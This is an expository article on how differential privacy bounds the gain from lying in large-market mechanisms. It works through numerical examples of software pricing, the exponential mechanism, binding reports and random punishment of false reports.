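# Using differential privacy to keep data providers truthful in large markets

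## What are truthful reporting, market power and differential privacy?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies rules for turning people's private information into a decision, such as a price, an allocation of school places or a set of driving directions. The people who hold the information also care about the decision, so they may lie. Computer scientists developed differential privacy so that a hospital or a census office could publish statistics while revealing very little about any one person. It caps how much one person's record can affect the output, which also limits what a person can gain by lying. This limit holds even among people who do not care about privacy, which Pai and Roth (2018) consider the more surprising use of the idea in their survey, *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. The cap reduces accuracy a great deal in a small group and very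 little in a large one, so most of the theory concerns large markets.

### One price from thousands of answers

A software seller who can make extra copies at no cost asks each buyer the most she would pay. For each possible price, the seller multiplies the price by the number of buyers who named at least that much. The seller then picks the price that brings in the most money and charges it to every buyer who named at least that much, while the others get no copy. *Redesigning Bitcoin's fee market* (Lavi, Sattath and Zohar, 2017) proposed this rule for selling space in a block of Bitcoin transactions and called it the monopolistic price mechanism.

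Suppose the only two buyers are Ann, who would pay up to $10 for the software, and Bob, who would pay up to $4. If both answer honestly, the seller can earn $10 by selling only to Ann or $8 by selling to both at $4. It charges $10, which is all the software is worth to Ann. If Ann says $2 instead, the seller expects to earn $4 whether it sells only to Bob at $4 or to both at $2. If ties go to the price that serves more buyers, Ann pays $2 and saves $8.

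With a thousand Anns and a thousand Bobs in the market, honest answers bring in $10,000 at a price of $10 and $8,000 at a price of $4. A single Ann can still save one cent by saying $9.99. The seller then earns $9,990 by selling either to the other 999 Anns at $10 or to all thousand at $9.99, and under the tie rule she gets the lower price. If she gives any lower answer, the price stays at $10 and she doesn't get a copy. Two hundred Anns would have to say $4 together before the $4 price earned as much as the $10 one.

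Lavi and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations, and Yao (2018) proved it in *An Incentive Analysis of some Bitcoin Fee Designs*. Yao measures the share of the honest price that a buyer can save with her best lie, which is 0.8 for Ann in the two-buyer market and 0.001 in the larger one. If buyers' values are independent draws from one distribution, the average buyer's possible saving tends to zero as the number of buyers grows. If the values also have an upper limit, the expected value of the largest saving available to any buyer tends to zero too. However, if values have no upper limit and the chance of a value above x is 1/x, the expected largest saving stays above a fixed positive number however many buyers there are, because the buyer with the highest value can be worth about as much to the seller as all the others together.

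Even with ordinary values, a large crowd can also fail to stop a lie from paying off. With 1,000 Anns and 1,499 Bobs, the $10 price earns $10,000 and the $4 price earns $9,996. If one Ann says $4, the $10 price earns only $9,990, so the seller drops the price to $4 for everybody. She and every other Ann save $6. Random values rarely produce such near-ties, which is why Yao's averages vanish, but near-ties are possible at every market size.

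Lavi and colleagues also studied an auction without this weakness. The seller splits the buyers at random into two halves, computes the best price for each half, and charges it to the other half. A buyer's answer then can't affect the price she faces, so she has no reason to understate what she would pay. But Yao proved that this auction never earns more than the single price does.

### What it means to report truthfully

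*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a general setting with n agents. Agent i has a type tᵢ, the private information that determines what she wants. In the software market, her type is the most she would pay. A mechanism M takes the reported types of all n agents and selects an outcome o, possibly with some randomness. Utility u(tᵢ, o) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good outcome o is for an agent of type tᵢ. A software buyer's utility is her value minus the price if she gets a copy and zero if she does not, with the dollar amounts divided by ten to fit the scale. The symbol t₋ᵢ stands for the reports of everyone except agent i.

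A report is a dominant strategy if it serves the agent at least as well as any other report, whatever the others send in. A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent. It is approximately truthful, with a possible gain of η, if for every agent i, every false report tᵢ′ and every set of reports t₋ᵢ from the others,

E[u(tᵢ, M(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[u(tᵢ, M(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ))] − η.

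The E is an average over the mechanism's own random choices, so the definition assumes that agents care about expected utility and are risk-neutral. When η = 0, the mechanism is exactly truthful.

The single-price rule fails the definition above, which covers every set of reports. Ann gains $6, or 0.6 on the utility scale, when she is in a near-tie, and near-ties can occur in markets of any size. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) sums up the results on this rule by calling honest bidding approximately dominant for a large number of users, which is a fair description of the average buyer facing randomly drawn competitors.

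Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, is most interested in mechanisms whose η falls to zero as n grows, a property he calls asymptotic truthfulness. Economists who study large markets have long accepted this property when exact truthfulness cannot be achieved, which is often. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, recall the classic obstacle, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if agents may have any preferences, a truthful mechanism is either trivial or a dictatorship. Payments get round the theorem when the goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's valuations, but not for most other goals.

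Two weaker standards, Nash equilibrium and ex-post equilibrium, are common in the literature. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by departing alone. Driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium in France, but it is not a dominant strategy, because it is best only while others do it too. Ex-post equilibrium is stronger than Nash equilibrium but weaker than dominance. Honest reporting is an ex-post equilibrium if it is best for each agent under every possible combination of true types, provided the others are honest too. An agent need not guess what the others know, but she does have to trust them to be honest. When her utility depends on no one's type but her own, honest reporting is an ex-post equilibrium exactly when it is a dominant strategy, because any lies the others tell are also reports that could have been true. Ex-post equilibrium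 and dominance can differ when agents' values are interdependent. For example, if bidders for an oil field each hold a private survey, one bidder's lie distorts the others' estimates of what the field is worth.

### Differential privacy

Call two sets of reports neighbours if they differ in the report of exactly one agent. A randomised mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours t and t′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

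Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S].

Either of the two can be t, so the probability cannot rise or fall by more than a factor of e^ε, and a smaller ε makes this limit tighter. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If an outcome has a 20% chance when Ann is honest, no lie of hers can raise the chance above 22.1% or lower it below 18.1%.

The definition of differential privacy dates from a 2006 conference paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, who first called it "indistinguishability". The journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), defines neighbours as databases that differ by the presence or absence of one person's record. In the 2006 version, neighbours had the same number of records and differed in the contents of one. The older convention suits mechanism design better because a liar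 replaces one report with another. Moving from the newer convention to the older at most doubles ε.

Dwork and colleagues also point out that a mechanism with no randomness either ignores its input or fails the definition for every ε. Under the seller's rule, for example, the probability of a $4 price in the near-tie goes from 0 to 1 when one Ann changes her answer, and no finite multiple of 0 reaches 1.

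### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

How much randomness is enough depends on what the mechanism computes. The sensitivity of a quantity f is the most that one agent's report can change it:

Δf = max |f(t) − f(t′)|, over all neighbours t and t′.

Suppose the seller with 2,000 buyers wants to publish only their average answer, and answers must lie between $0 and $10. A buyer who switches from one extreme to the other moves the average by $10/2,000, so the sensitivity Δf is half a cent. The Laplace mechanism publishes the average f(t) plus a random number Y with density (1/(2b))·e^(−|y|/b). This density is symmetric and peaks at zero, and the designer sets its width b to Δf/ε. With ε = 0.1, b is five cents, so the published figure is off by five cents on average and by more than fifteen cents about one time in twenty.

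This satisfies the definition because, for any published figure z, the ratio of its density under t to its density under t′ is exp((|z − f(t′)| − |z − f(t)|)/b). By the triangle inequality, the numerator of the exponent is at most |f(t) − f(t′)|, which is at most Δf, so the ratio is at most exp(Δf/b) = e^ε. In the market of a thousand Anns and a thousand Bobs, honest answers average $7.00. If one Ann says $4, the average falls to $6.997, which makes any particular published figure at most about 6% more or less likely. Anything the seller computes from the noisy average alone, such as a price, is differentially private with the same ε.

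The noise needed for a given ε shrinks as the number of buyers grows. With 20 buyers, the sensitivity is fifty cents and b is $5, which makes the published average useless. With 200,000 buyers, the seller can keep the five-cent noise and lower ε to 0.001. But if ε is far below 1/n, even changing all n reports barely moves the distribution of outputs, and the seller would publish much the same figures whether everyone reported $10 or $0.

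Adding noise works for an average but badly for a price. If the best price is $10 and noise raises it by one cent, the seller sells nothing. The best price also has a large sensitivity, since one answer out of 2,499 moved it by $6, so the noise would have to be on the scale of dollars. Revenue at a given price is much easier to work with, because one answer changes it by at most that price. However, Nissim and colleagues warn that a single report may hardly affect how good each option looks and still radically change which option is best.

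### Two kinds of market power

In everyday economics, a firm has market power if it can move prices. Large-market theory and differential privacy both depend on agents having little market power, but the term has two meanings, and the results in this field depend on which is meant.

One kind of influence an agent can have is the effect of her actions on other agents' payoffs. Game theorists call a game λ-large if a change in one player's action changes any other player's payoff by at most λ. The player's own payoff can change by any amount. Dwork and Roth give the example of commuting, where Alice can double her own journey time by taking a silly route but barely affect anyone else's.

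An agent can also affect the mechanism's output through what she reports. In the software market, once the seller has posted a price, one buyer's purchase doesn't affect any other buyer because copies never run out, so λ is zero. But in the near-tie, a single answer changed the price that 2,499 people faced.

Dwork and Roth make the same separation with a game about weekend trips. Each of n people goes to the beach or to the mountains, and everyone likes company. If p is the share of people at the beach, a beach type gets 10p there and 5(1 − p) in the mountains, while a mountain type gets 5p at the beach and 10(1 − p) in the mountains. One person's choice changes anyone else's payoff by at most 10/n. Everyone going to the beach is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains. Suppose a mechanism collects reported types and sends everyone to the beach if beach types are in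 the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain types and 500 beach types, all 1,001 go to the beach and each mountain type gets 5. If one mountain type claims to prefer the beach, everyone goes to the mountains and she gets 10. A skeptic could dismiss this example because the rule perversely sends the majority where they would rather not go. The seller's rule is harder to dismiss because a seller who wants money would use it.

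Conversely, a navigation service could give directions that barely depend on any one driver's destination, yet a lorry driver could still block the only bridge.

The first kind of market power comes from the situation, such as the fixed capacity of roads, but the second depends on the rule, so a designer can reduce it by choosing a different rule. Economists studied this second kind before 2006 under the name of influence, usually as an average over what agents believe about each other. Nissim and colleagues describe differential privacy as the worst-case counterpart that does not depend on those beliefs.

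In 2007, McSherry and Talwar linked differential privacy to truthful reporting in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. They argued that participants with a limited effect on the outcome "have limited incentive to lie", whatever their utilities. Their main application was pricing, where one participant can dramatically shift the best price. In their method, the seller draws the price at random, and prices that would earn more are exponentially more likely. This rule is now called the exponential mechanism.

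## Why does differential privacy limit the gain from lying?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's report can change the probability of an event, such as a price below $5. This also limits how much a lie can change that person's expected utility, and McSherry and Talwar's result relies on this fact. Roth proves that defining privacy as a limit on changes in expected utility is equivalent to defining it as a limit on changes in probability.

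### From probabilities to expected utility

A mechanism M is ε-differentially private exactly when, for every pair of neighbours t and t′ and every function u that gives each outcome a value of zero or more,

E[u(M(t))] ≤ e^ε · E[u(M(t′))].

This follows from the original definition. Expected utility is the sum of u(o) · Pr[M(t) = o] over all outcomes o, and privacy caps each probability at e^ε · Pr[M(t′) = o]. Because u(o) is never negative, replacing each probability with its cap can't make the sum smaller, and the new sum is e^ε times the expected utility under t′. The converse also holds. For any set S of outcomes, if u is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, the expected value of u is the probability of S, so the inequality becomes the original definition.

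The designer doesn't need to know u. Ann may care only about the price of her software, or she may own shares in the seller and want a high price. In *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, Nissim and Xiao let u be a person's expected utility tomorrow given what the mechanism publishes today, so the limit on the gain from lying also covers consequences nobody has foreseen.

Now let a be Ann's expected utility when she is honest and b her expected utility from some lie, while everyone else's reports stay the same. Her utility is always between 0 and 1. Privacy gives b ≤ e^ε · a, which is the same as a ≥ e^(−ε) · b. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε, a is at least b − εb, and since b is at most 1, a is at least b − ε. The lie therefore gains her at most ε, whatever the others report, so every ε-differentially private mechanism is approximately truthful with a possible gain of ε. In the software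 market, where 1 on the utility scale stands for $10, ε = 0.01 leaves Ann at most ten cents to gain. (The argument never uses the fact that her first report was the true one, so it makes every report nearly optimal, including the false ones.)

Some texts give the limit as 2ε because they round differently. McSherry and Talwar express the gain as a share of a instead of b, so it is at most (e^ε − 1) · a, which is at most e^ε − 1. Pai and Roth then replace e^ε − 1 with 2ε, which is larger for every ε up to 1. When ε = 0.1, the argument above gives a limit of 0.1, McSherry and Talwar's is 0.105, and Pai and Roth's is 0.2. The largest possible gain is about half of ε. Ann's shortfall from a perfect outcome, 1 − u, is never negative, so privacy also gives 1 − a ≤ e^ε · (1 − b). Adding this to b ≤ e^ε · a and solving for b − a gives a gain of at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.05 when ε = 0.1. The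 results about large markets don't depend on which of these constants is used.

### Allowing a small chance of failure

Many useful mechanisms, including those that add normally distributed noise, satisfy only a weaker condition with a second parameter δ:

Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose the seller normally draws the price by an ε-private method, but one time in a thousand she charges the exact revenue-maximising price. This satisfies the condition with δ = 0.001. When two prices are nearly tied for the highest revenue, Ann can still influence the price by lying, but her lie is certain to change it only in that one case in a thousand.

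Kananian, Sujanani and Zahedi (2026), in *Asymptotically Fair and Truthful Allocation of Public Goods*, proved that a liar then gains at most ε + δ. They knew of no earlier proof for δ above zero. Adding up outcomes one at a time no longer works, because each outcome would bring its own δ, and a million outcomes would bring a million of them. Instead, for each number x between 0 and 1, they take the set of all outcomes that give the agent a utility above x. Privacy applies to this set as a whole, so

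Pr[u(M(t)) > x] ≥ e^(−ε) · Pr[u(M(t′)) > x] − δ.

The average of any random quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral of Pr[quantity > x] from x = 0 to x = 1. Integrating both sides over x therefore turns the probabilities into expected utilities and leaves δ unchanged, because the interval has length 1. This gives a ≥ e^(−ε) · b − δ ≥ (1 − ε) · b − δ.

A δ that is too large to protect privacy can still be small enough to keep the gain from lying low. For example, a mechanism that picks √n of n people at random and publishes their reports in full satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/√n, because each person has a 1/√n chance of exposure. In a population of a million, it exposes a thousand people, which would be unacceptable for hospital records. But a liar gains at most 0.001 from it. Kananian and colleagues use a δ proportional to 1/√n in their algorithm for dividing a public budget.

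### Losses and very large stakes

The utility form of privacy requires u to be non-negative, and Roth warns that the limit on the ratio can fail otherwise. Suppose Ann has a side bet that pays her $1 if the price comes out below $5 and costs her $1 otherwise. If the chances are even, her expected winnings are zero. A lie that raises the chance of winning to 52.5% gives her an expected five cents. That change in probability is well within what ε = 0.1 allows, but the limit on the ratio would require her expected winnings to stay at zero.

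The limit on the gain from lying still holds when utilities can be negative, because the gain is a difference between utilities. If utilities run from −1 to 1, adding 1 to all of them shifts the range to 0 to 2 without changing the differences between them, so the possible gain is at most 2ε. Nissim and Xiao get 2(e^ε − 1) by treating an agent's gains and losses as two separate non-negative functions, which is another source of the factor of two in the literature. In general, an agent whose best and worst outcomes differ in utility by W can gain at most about Wε by lying.

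If W has no limit, neither does the gain from lying. For example, a reseller might have a contract that pays her $5 million if the price comes out below $5. If the chance of that is 50% when she is honest, ε = 0.01 lets one false report raise it to 50.5%, which is worth about $25,000 to her. She has no more influence on the price than any other buyer, but she has much more at stake. Her gain is still limited in proportion to her expected payoff of $2.5 million, which can't rise by more than about 1%. With δ above zero, the proportional limit fails too. An event that is impossible when she is honest can have probability δ when she lies, and if she values that event highly enough, she will lie.

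### Several mechanisms, and several liars

Suppose the seller publishes a noisy average of the buyers' answers and also draws a price at random, with separate randomness for each. The probability of any pair of results is the product of the two probabilities. One buyer's answer changes them by factors of at most e^(ε₁) and e^(ε₂), so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂), and the pair is private with parameter ε₁ + ε₂. The same holds if the seller looks at the average before choosing how to draw the price, as long as the drawing method is private for every average she might see. McSherry and Talwar proved that the ε's add up this way for any sequence of private mechanisms.

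Pai and Roth point out that exactly truthful mechanisms do not generally combine in this way. For example, two galleries might each sell one copy of the same print by a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each auction alone is truthful, since a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what she pays. Ann would pay $10 for a print, Cy $6 and Bob $4, and each wants only one. The galleries hold their auctions one after the other using the same three bids, and the winner of the first drops out of the second. If Ann bids honestly, she wins the first print and pays $6. If she bids $5, Cy wins the first print, and Ann wins the second and pays Bob's bid of $4.

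Differential privacy also limits what a group can gain by lying together. If k agents change their reports, we can treat this as k single changes. Each one multiplies any probability by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(kε). By the earlier argument, each member of the coalition then gains at most kε. McSherry and Talwar describe their mechanisms as "automatically resilient to coalitions". Side payments don't help the members, because the utility inequality also applies to the sum of their utilities, and payments between members leave that sum unchanged.

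Ordinary truthful mechanisms offer no such protection against collusion. With a single print for sale, Ann could pay Cy $1 to stay out of the auction. The price would fall from $6 to $4, leaving each of them $1 better off.

The protection weakens as the number of colluding buyers, k, grows, because the limit on each buyer's gain is kε. With ε = 0.01, ten colluding buyers can each gain at most 0.1, or $1 on the ten-dollar scale. For 200 buyers like Ann, the number it took to bring down the price in the market of 2,000 buyers, the limit is 2, which has no effect because no one can gain more than 1. A designer worried about coalitions of size k has to set ε well below 1/k.

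### The exponential mechanism

The argument so far covers any private mechanism, including one that ignores all reports, but a designer also wants a good outcome. The exponential mechanism randomises the choice among options instead of adding noise to a price, because that noise can ruin the price.

The designer lists the possible options R and a score q(t, r) for how good option r is when the reports are t. Let Δ be the largest sensitivity of any single option's score. The mechanism then picks option r with probability proportional to

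exp(ε · q(t, r) / (2Δ)).

For the proof of privacy, compare the probability of r under two neighbouring sets of reports. It is the weight of r divided by the total weight of all options. One changed report moves q(t, r) by at most Δ, so the weight of r changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Every other weight also changes by at most e^(ε/2), and so does their total. The fraction therefore changes by at most e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε. (McSherry and Talwar's original version leaves out the 2Δ and has a privacy parameter of 2εΔ, which is the same result in different units.)

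In the software market, a price of $10 earns just $4 more than a price of $4. Suppose the seller considers only these two prices and sets ε = 0.1. Then Δ is $10, the most that one buyer pays, and the weight of a price is exp(revenue/$200). If all buyers answer honestly, the seller chooses $10 with a 50.5% chance. If one buyer like Ann says $4 instead, the chance falls to about 49.3%. Her lie now saves her about seven cents on average, compared with a certain $6 when the seller always chose the price with the highest revenue.

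Because the price is drawn at random, the seller sometimes charges the worse one. In a near-tie, that costs her $4. With a thousand Anns and a thousand Bobs, the revenue gap between the two prices is $2,000, and the worse price, $4, comes up about once in 22,000 draws. With just one Ann and one Bob, the gap is $2, and she draws the better price only slightly more than half the time.

The general accuracy bound has a short proof. Let OPT be the best score, and call an option bad if its score is below OPT − s. The weight of a bad option is at most exp(ε(OPT − s)/(2Δ)), and there are at most |R| of them. The total weight is at least that of the best option, exp(ε · OPT/(2Δ)). The chance of drawing any bad option is therefore at most |R| · exp(−εs/(2Δ)). Setting this equal to β and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, the score falls short of the best by no more than

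(2Δ/ε) · ln(|R|/β).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. As the market grows, total revenue grows but the loss does not, so the loss becomes a smaller share of revenue.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so the designer can allow a great many. Suppose a seller of ten products considers 100 possible prices for each, which makes 10²⁰ price lists, and no buyer spends more than $1 in total. With ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about $9,800, compared with about $1,500 for a single product with 100 prices. However, Kananian and colleagues point out that drawing an outcome at random from such a distribution over many dimensions is a serious practical problem.

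*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) shows that when the score is the sum of the agents' own values, suitable payments remove the remaining gain from lying and make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful. The mechanism's probabilities maximise the expected total value plus a fixed reward for randomness, so it can charge each agent for the loss that her report causes everyone else, as a second-price auction does. The software seller can't use this method because a seller's revenue is not a sum of buyers' values.

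### Pricing software for a million buyers

McSherry and Talwar applied the exponential mechanism to the seller's problem. Suppose buyers' values lie between $0 and $1. The seller lists the prices 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 and scores each by the revenue it would earn. One buyer can change that revenue by at most $1, so Δ = 1. The seller then uses the mechanism to draw a price, and every buyer who reported a value at least that high must buy at that price.

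The price is differentially private, but the sale is not, because at any given price Ann's own answer determines whether she gets a copy. The proof of truthfulness therefore has two steps. First, at any fixed price, Ann does best by answering honestly, because she then buys exactly when the price is no more than her value, so lying can help her only by making low prices more likely. Second, an honest buyer's payoff at any price is between 0 and 1, so privacy limits her gain from this shift to ε. Overstating her value can leave her with a loss, but the proof doesn't need to bound that loss, because it compares only the payoffs of honest buying under the price distributions that result from her honest answer and from her lie.

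Revenue is lost in two ways. The best price may fall between two prices on the list, and rounding it down costs at most 1/n per buyer, or $1 in all. The random draw costs at most (2/ε) · ln(n/β) with probability 1 − β. If one million buyers have values spread uniformly from $0 to $1, a price of p sells to a share 1 − p of them, so the best price is 50 cents and earns $250,000. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the bound on the loss is 200 · ln(20,000,000), which is about $3,400, or 1.3% of the revenue. At this ε, no buyer can gain more than a cent by lying.

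With 10,000 buyers, the best price earns $2,500 and the bound on the loss is about $2,440, so the seller is guaranteed only about $60. A seller who picked a price at random, without reading any answers, would earn about $1,670 on average. The bound is this large partly because the price list is long, and Pai and Roth choose the list's step size to balance the two losses. With a step of two cents, the list has 50 prices and the bound falls to about $1,580, which is still a weak guarantee.

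The actual loss is much smaller than the bound. This market earns n · p(1 − p) at price p, so the chance of drawing p follows a bell curve centred on 50 cents with variance 1/(εn). The revenue lost at p is n · (p − ½)². The average loss is therefore about 1/ε, or $100, whether there are 10,000 buyers or a million, and the loss exceeds $400 less than one time in twenty. The bound is loose because it also covers markets in which one price earns much more than all the others. Here, a wide band of prices around 50 cents earns almost as much as the best price. McSherry and Talwar's general theorem accounts for this by using the share of options that are close to the best instead of the number of options. For the market with 10,000 buyers, this lowers the bound to about $1,450.

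### What exact truthfulness costs

The seller could instead use an exactly truthful auction, the one that splits buyers at random into two halves and charges each half the best price for the other. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing Mechanism Design to Algorithm Design via Machine Learning*, analysed it with tools from machine learning. If each possible price is 1 + α times the one below it and no buyer's value exceeds h, the loss with probability 1 − β is at most

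8 · √(h · OPT · ln(1/(αβ))),

plus a share of about α for rounding. Since the best revenue OPT usually grows in proportion to n, this loss grows like √n. It comes from sampling error, as two random halves of a crowd never look exactly alike.

A simpler truthful rule, which offers each buyer the price that would earn the most from all the others, can fail badly. Suppose exactly half of n buyers value the good at $1 and half at $2, so that charging everyone either price earns $n. The rule offers each $2 buyer a price of $1, and offers each $1 buyer a price of $2, which they refuse. The seller earns only half of $n. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof by Goldberg and Hartline that no exactly truthful auction can charge everyone the same price and still come close to the best profit. The private auction does charge everyone the same price, but it is only approximately truthful.

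The table compares the bounds on lost revenue when values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $1 and the failure chance is 5%. The bound for the random halves also uses price steps of 0.1%.

| Buyers | Best revenue | Private price, ε = 0.01 | Private price, ε = 1/√n | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,500 | $2,440 | $2,440 | $1,300 |
| 1 million | $250,000 | $3,400 | $34,000 | $13,000 |
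| 100 million | $25 million | $4,300 | $430,000 | $150,000 |

For a fixed ε, the private price loses on the order of log(n)/ε, which in large markets is far less than the √n lost by the exactly truthful auction. Roth calls this an exponential improvement in return for giving up exact truthfulness. However, with ε fixed, the small amount a buyer could gain by lying has the same limit however large the market becomes. For that limit to approach zero, ε has to fall as n grows, and Roth suggests 1/√n as one possibility. The loss is then on the order of √n · log n, which is worse than the exactly truthful auction's (see the fourth column). Pai and Roth's choice of 1/log n keeps most of the advantage, since the loss is then on the order of (log n)², but with a million buyers it still allows a gain of about seven cents on a good worth at most a dollar.

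## If no single report matters much, why tell the truth?

The proof that an agent gains at most about ε by lying works for any two reports, so the agent also gains at most about ε by being honest. Nissim and colleagues raised this objection to McSherry and Talwar's approach. A smaller ε weakens the incentives to lie and to be honest equally, so a proof that honesty is nearly optimal gives little reason to expect honest reports.

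One reply is that telling the truth is easiest, because a liar has to work out which lie would help, and that often depends on what everyone else says. This is somewhat persuasive in a market like Ann's, where the best lie depends on how close the two prices are. Nissim and colleagues therefore built a market in which one simple lie helps the liar in every case.

### A market in which lying is dominant

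Suppose every buyer values the software at either $0.70 or $1.20, and the seller considers only two prices, $0.50 and $1. The seller draws the price with the exponential mechanism and posts it, and anyone may then buy, whatever value she reported. Every buyer prefers the lower price. If a buyer who values the software at $1.20 reports $0.70, she lowers the apparent revenue at $1 by a dollar and leaves the revenue at $0.50 unchanged. Lying is her dominant strategy, because it makes the lower price more likely whatever the others report and never stops her from buying.

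With 1,000 buyers worth $1.20 and ε = 0.1, honest reports make the $1 price almost certain, and the seller earns $1,000. If everyone plays the dominant strategy and lies, the $0.50 price is almost certain and the seller earns $500. Each buyer gains at most about 0.6 cents by lying, and less than a trillionth of a dollar when all the others are honest, but she has no reason to forgo even that. The mechanism is approximately truthful, as the theorem states, but it still loses half the revenue because McSherry and Talwar's revenue guarantee assumes honest reports. Xiao later found a second such example, which Nissim and colleagues mention, in the problem of where to build public facilities.

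Chen, Chong and colleagues conclude in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* that the results of such mechanisms are hard to predict and that agents may lie solely because they care about their privacy.

### Making the report binding

A buyer in this market loses nothing by lying, because she can report $0.70 and still buy at $1. If the seller instead makes reports binding, as in the sale to a million buyers, the software goes to exactly the people who reported at least the price. A buyer who values the software at $1.20 then misses a $0.20 gain whenever she reports $0.70 and the price is $1.

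Let h be the chance of the $1 price if she is honest and h′ the chance if she lies. The lie saves her $0.50 when it changes the price, which is worth 0.50 · (h − h′) on average. It costs her $0.20 when the price is $1 anyway, or 0.20 · h′ on average. Since the lie reduces the weight of the $1 price by a factor of e^(ε/2) and leaves the other weight alone, h is at most e^(ε/2) · h′. With ε = 0.1, the average saving is at most 0.026 · h′, far below the average cost of 0.20 · h′. A buyer who values the good at $0.70 has no reason to overstate either, because that makes the $1 price more likely and obliges her to pay it. Honesty is now an exactly dominant strategy for everyone, with the same price rule and the same ε.

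This worked because the buyer would have lost a good deal by being unable to buy at the higher price. Suppose the possible prices are $4 and $10, and Ann values the good at exactly $10. She loses nothing when she cannot buy at $10, so even with binding reports she still saves seven cents on average by reporting $4. In general, honesty remains only approximately optimal.

Roth proves the general statement. Let a mechanism M choose a public outcome o in an ε-private way, and then give agent i a personal result f(o, tᵢ′) that depends on the outcome and on her own report tᵢ′. Suppose that for every fixed o, an honest report gets her the best result available. In the software market, o is the price and f decides whether she buys. Write t for the reports when she is honest and t′ for the reports when she lies. Then

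E[u(f(M(t), tᵢ))] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[u(f(M(t′), tᵢ))] ≥ e^(−ε) · E[u(f(M(t′), tᵢ′))].

The first step applies the utility form of privacy to an agent whose personal result fits her true type. The second step holds because, for each outcome, the true type gets the better result. The last expression is e^(−ε) times her expected utility from lying, so she gains at most ε by lying.

The second step also makes some lies hurt the person who tells them. Let c be the average amount she loses, over the outcomes that follow her lie, because her personal result fits the wrong type. The inequalities then show that honesty beats the lie by at least c − ε, so any lie with c above ε leaves her worse off. Privacy alone did not guarantee a loss from any lie. The remaining lies give her the right result in nearly every likely outcome, and many of them are harmless. If the price is almost always near 50 cents, a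 buyer who values the item at 90 cents but reports 80 loses almost nothing. Her lie also changes only the revenue at prices between 80 and 90 cents, which the seller almost never draws.

Binding reports are not enough to keep buyers truthful without privacy. Nissim and colleagues describe a market for software with n buyers, each of whom values it at either 1/n of a dollar or a little over $1. The seller can charge 1/n of a dollar or $1, and charges $1 if any buyer reports the higher value. If a thousand buyers all value the software at $1.10 but report a tenth of a cent, each gets it for a tenth of a cent. A buyer who tells the truth raises the price to $1 and cuts her own payoff from nearly $1.10 to 10 cents. Everyone reporting a tenth of a cent is therefore a Nash equilibrium even when reports are binding, and the seller earns $1 instead of $1,000.

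Binding reports require enforcement. The seller must collect from people who overstated their value. She must also turn away people who understated it and are now willing to pay, losing a sale each time. Nissim and colleagues argue that such power is more common than it sounds, because anyone who levies taxes or collects auction payments already has it. A school district could likewise admit each child only to the school nearest the address the parents reported.

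### Punishing lies at random

Binding reports deter a lie only if the outcomes that expose it are likely enough. Nissim and colleagues ensure this by sometimes choosing the outcome at random, without using the reports, which gives every outcome some chance.

In their illustration, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person attends the funded programme she likes better. Her utility is 3 for her favourite, 2 for the next and 1 for the last. If the government adds up the reported utilities and funds the two programmes with the highest totals, someone whose two favourites are competing for the second funded place has reason to rank her second choice last. Suppose instead that with probability 1 − q the government draws a pair by the exponential mechanism and lets everyone choose between the two. With probability q it ignores the reports and draws one of the three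 pairs, each equally likely, then assigns each person to the programme she ranked higher. Any false ranking reverses the order of at least one pair of programmes. The uniform draw has a one-in-three chance of picking that pair, in which case the government assigns the liar to the programme she likes less.

The size of the punishment depends on the gap of the problem, written γ. Let r(t, o) be the best response to outcome o for someone of type t, such as the programme she would choose. Then

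γ = min over all agents and all t ≠ t′ of max over o of [u(t, o, r(t, o)) − u(t, o, r(t′, o))].

Each possible lie causes its largest loss in some outcome, and γ is the smallest of these largest losses. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, each step between the retraining programmes is worth 0.5, so γ = 0.5.

The blind draw picks each of the |O| outcomes with probability 1/|O|, and a binding report never helps a liar once the outcome is fixed. A liar therefore loses at least γ/|O| on average in the blind draw, while in the private draw she gains at most 2ε, the cautious limit that Nissim and colleagues use. Honesty is strictly dominant if

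2ε ≤ qγ/|O|.

For the retraining programmes this means q ≥ 12ε, so with ε = 0.001 the government must draw blindly at least 1.2% of the time. The punishment for lying doesn't shrink as the population grows. Nissim and colleagues contrast this with another blind rule, which lets one randomly chosen person decide for everybody and rewards honesty only by an amount proportional to 1/n.

The condition also settles how to choose ε, which Nissim and colleagues complain that McSherry and Talwar leave open. Suppose the aim is the highest average utility, which one report can change by at most 1/n. The blind draw costs at most q, which is 2ε|O|/γ. The private draw costs at most 2 ln|O|/(εn) on average. (That bound follows from a formula about entropy, explained below.) The two losses are equal when ε = √(γ ln|O|/(n|O|)), and the total is then

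4 · √(|O| ln|O| / (γn)).

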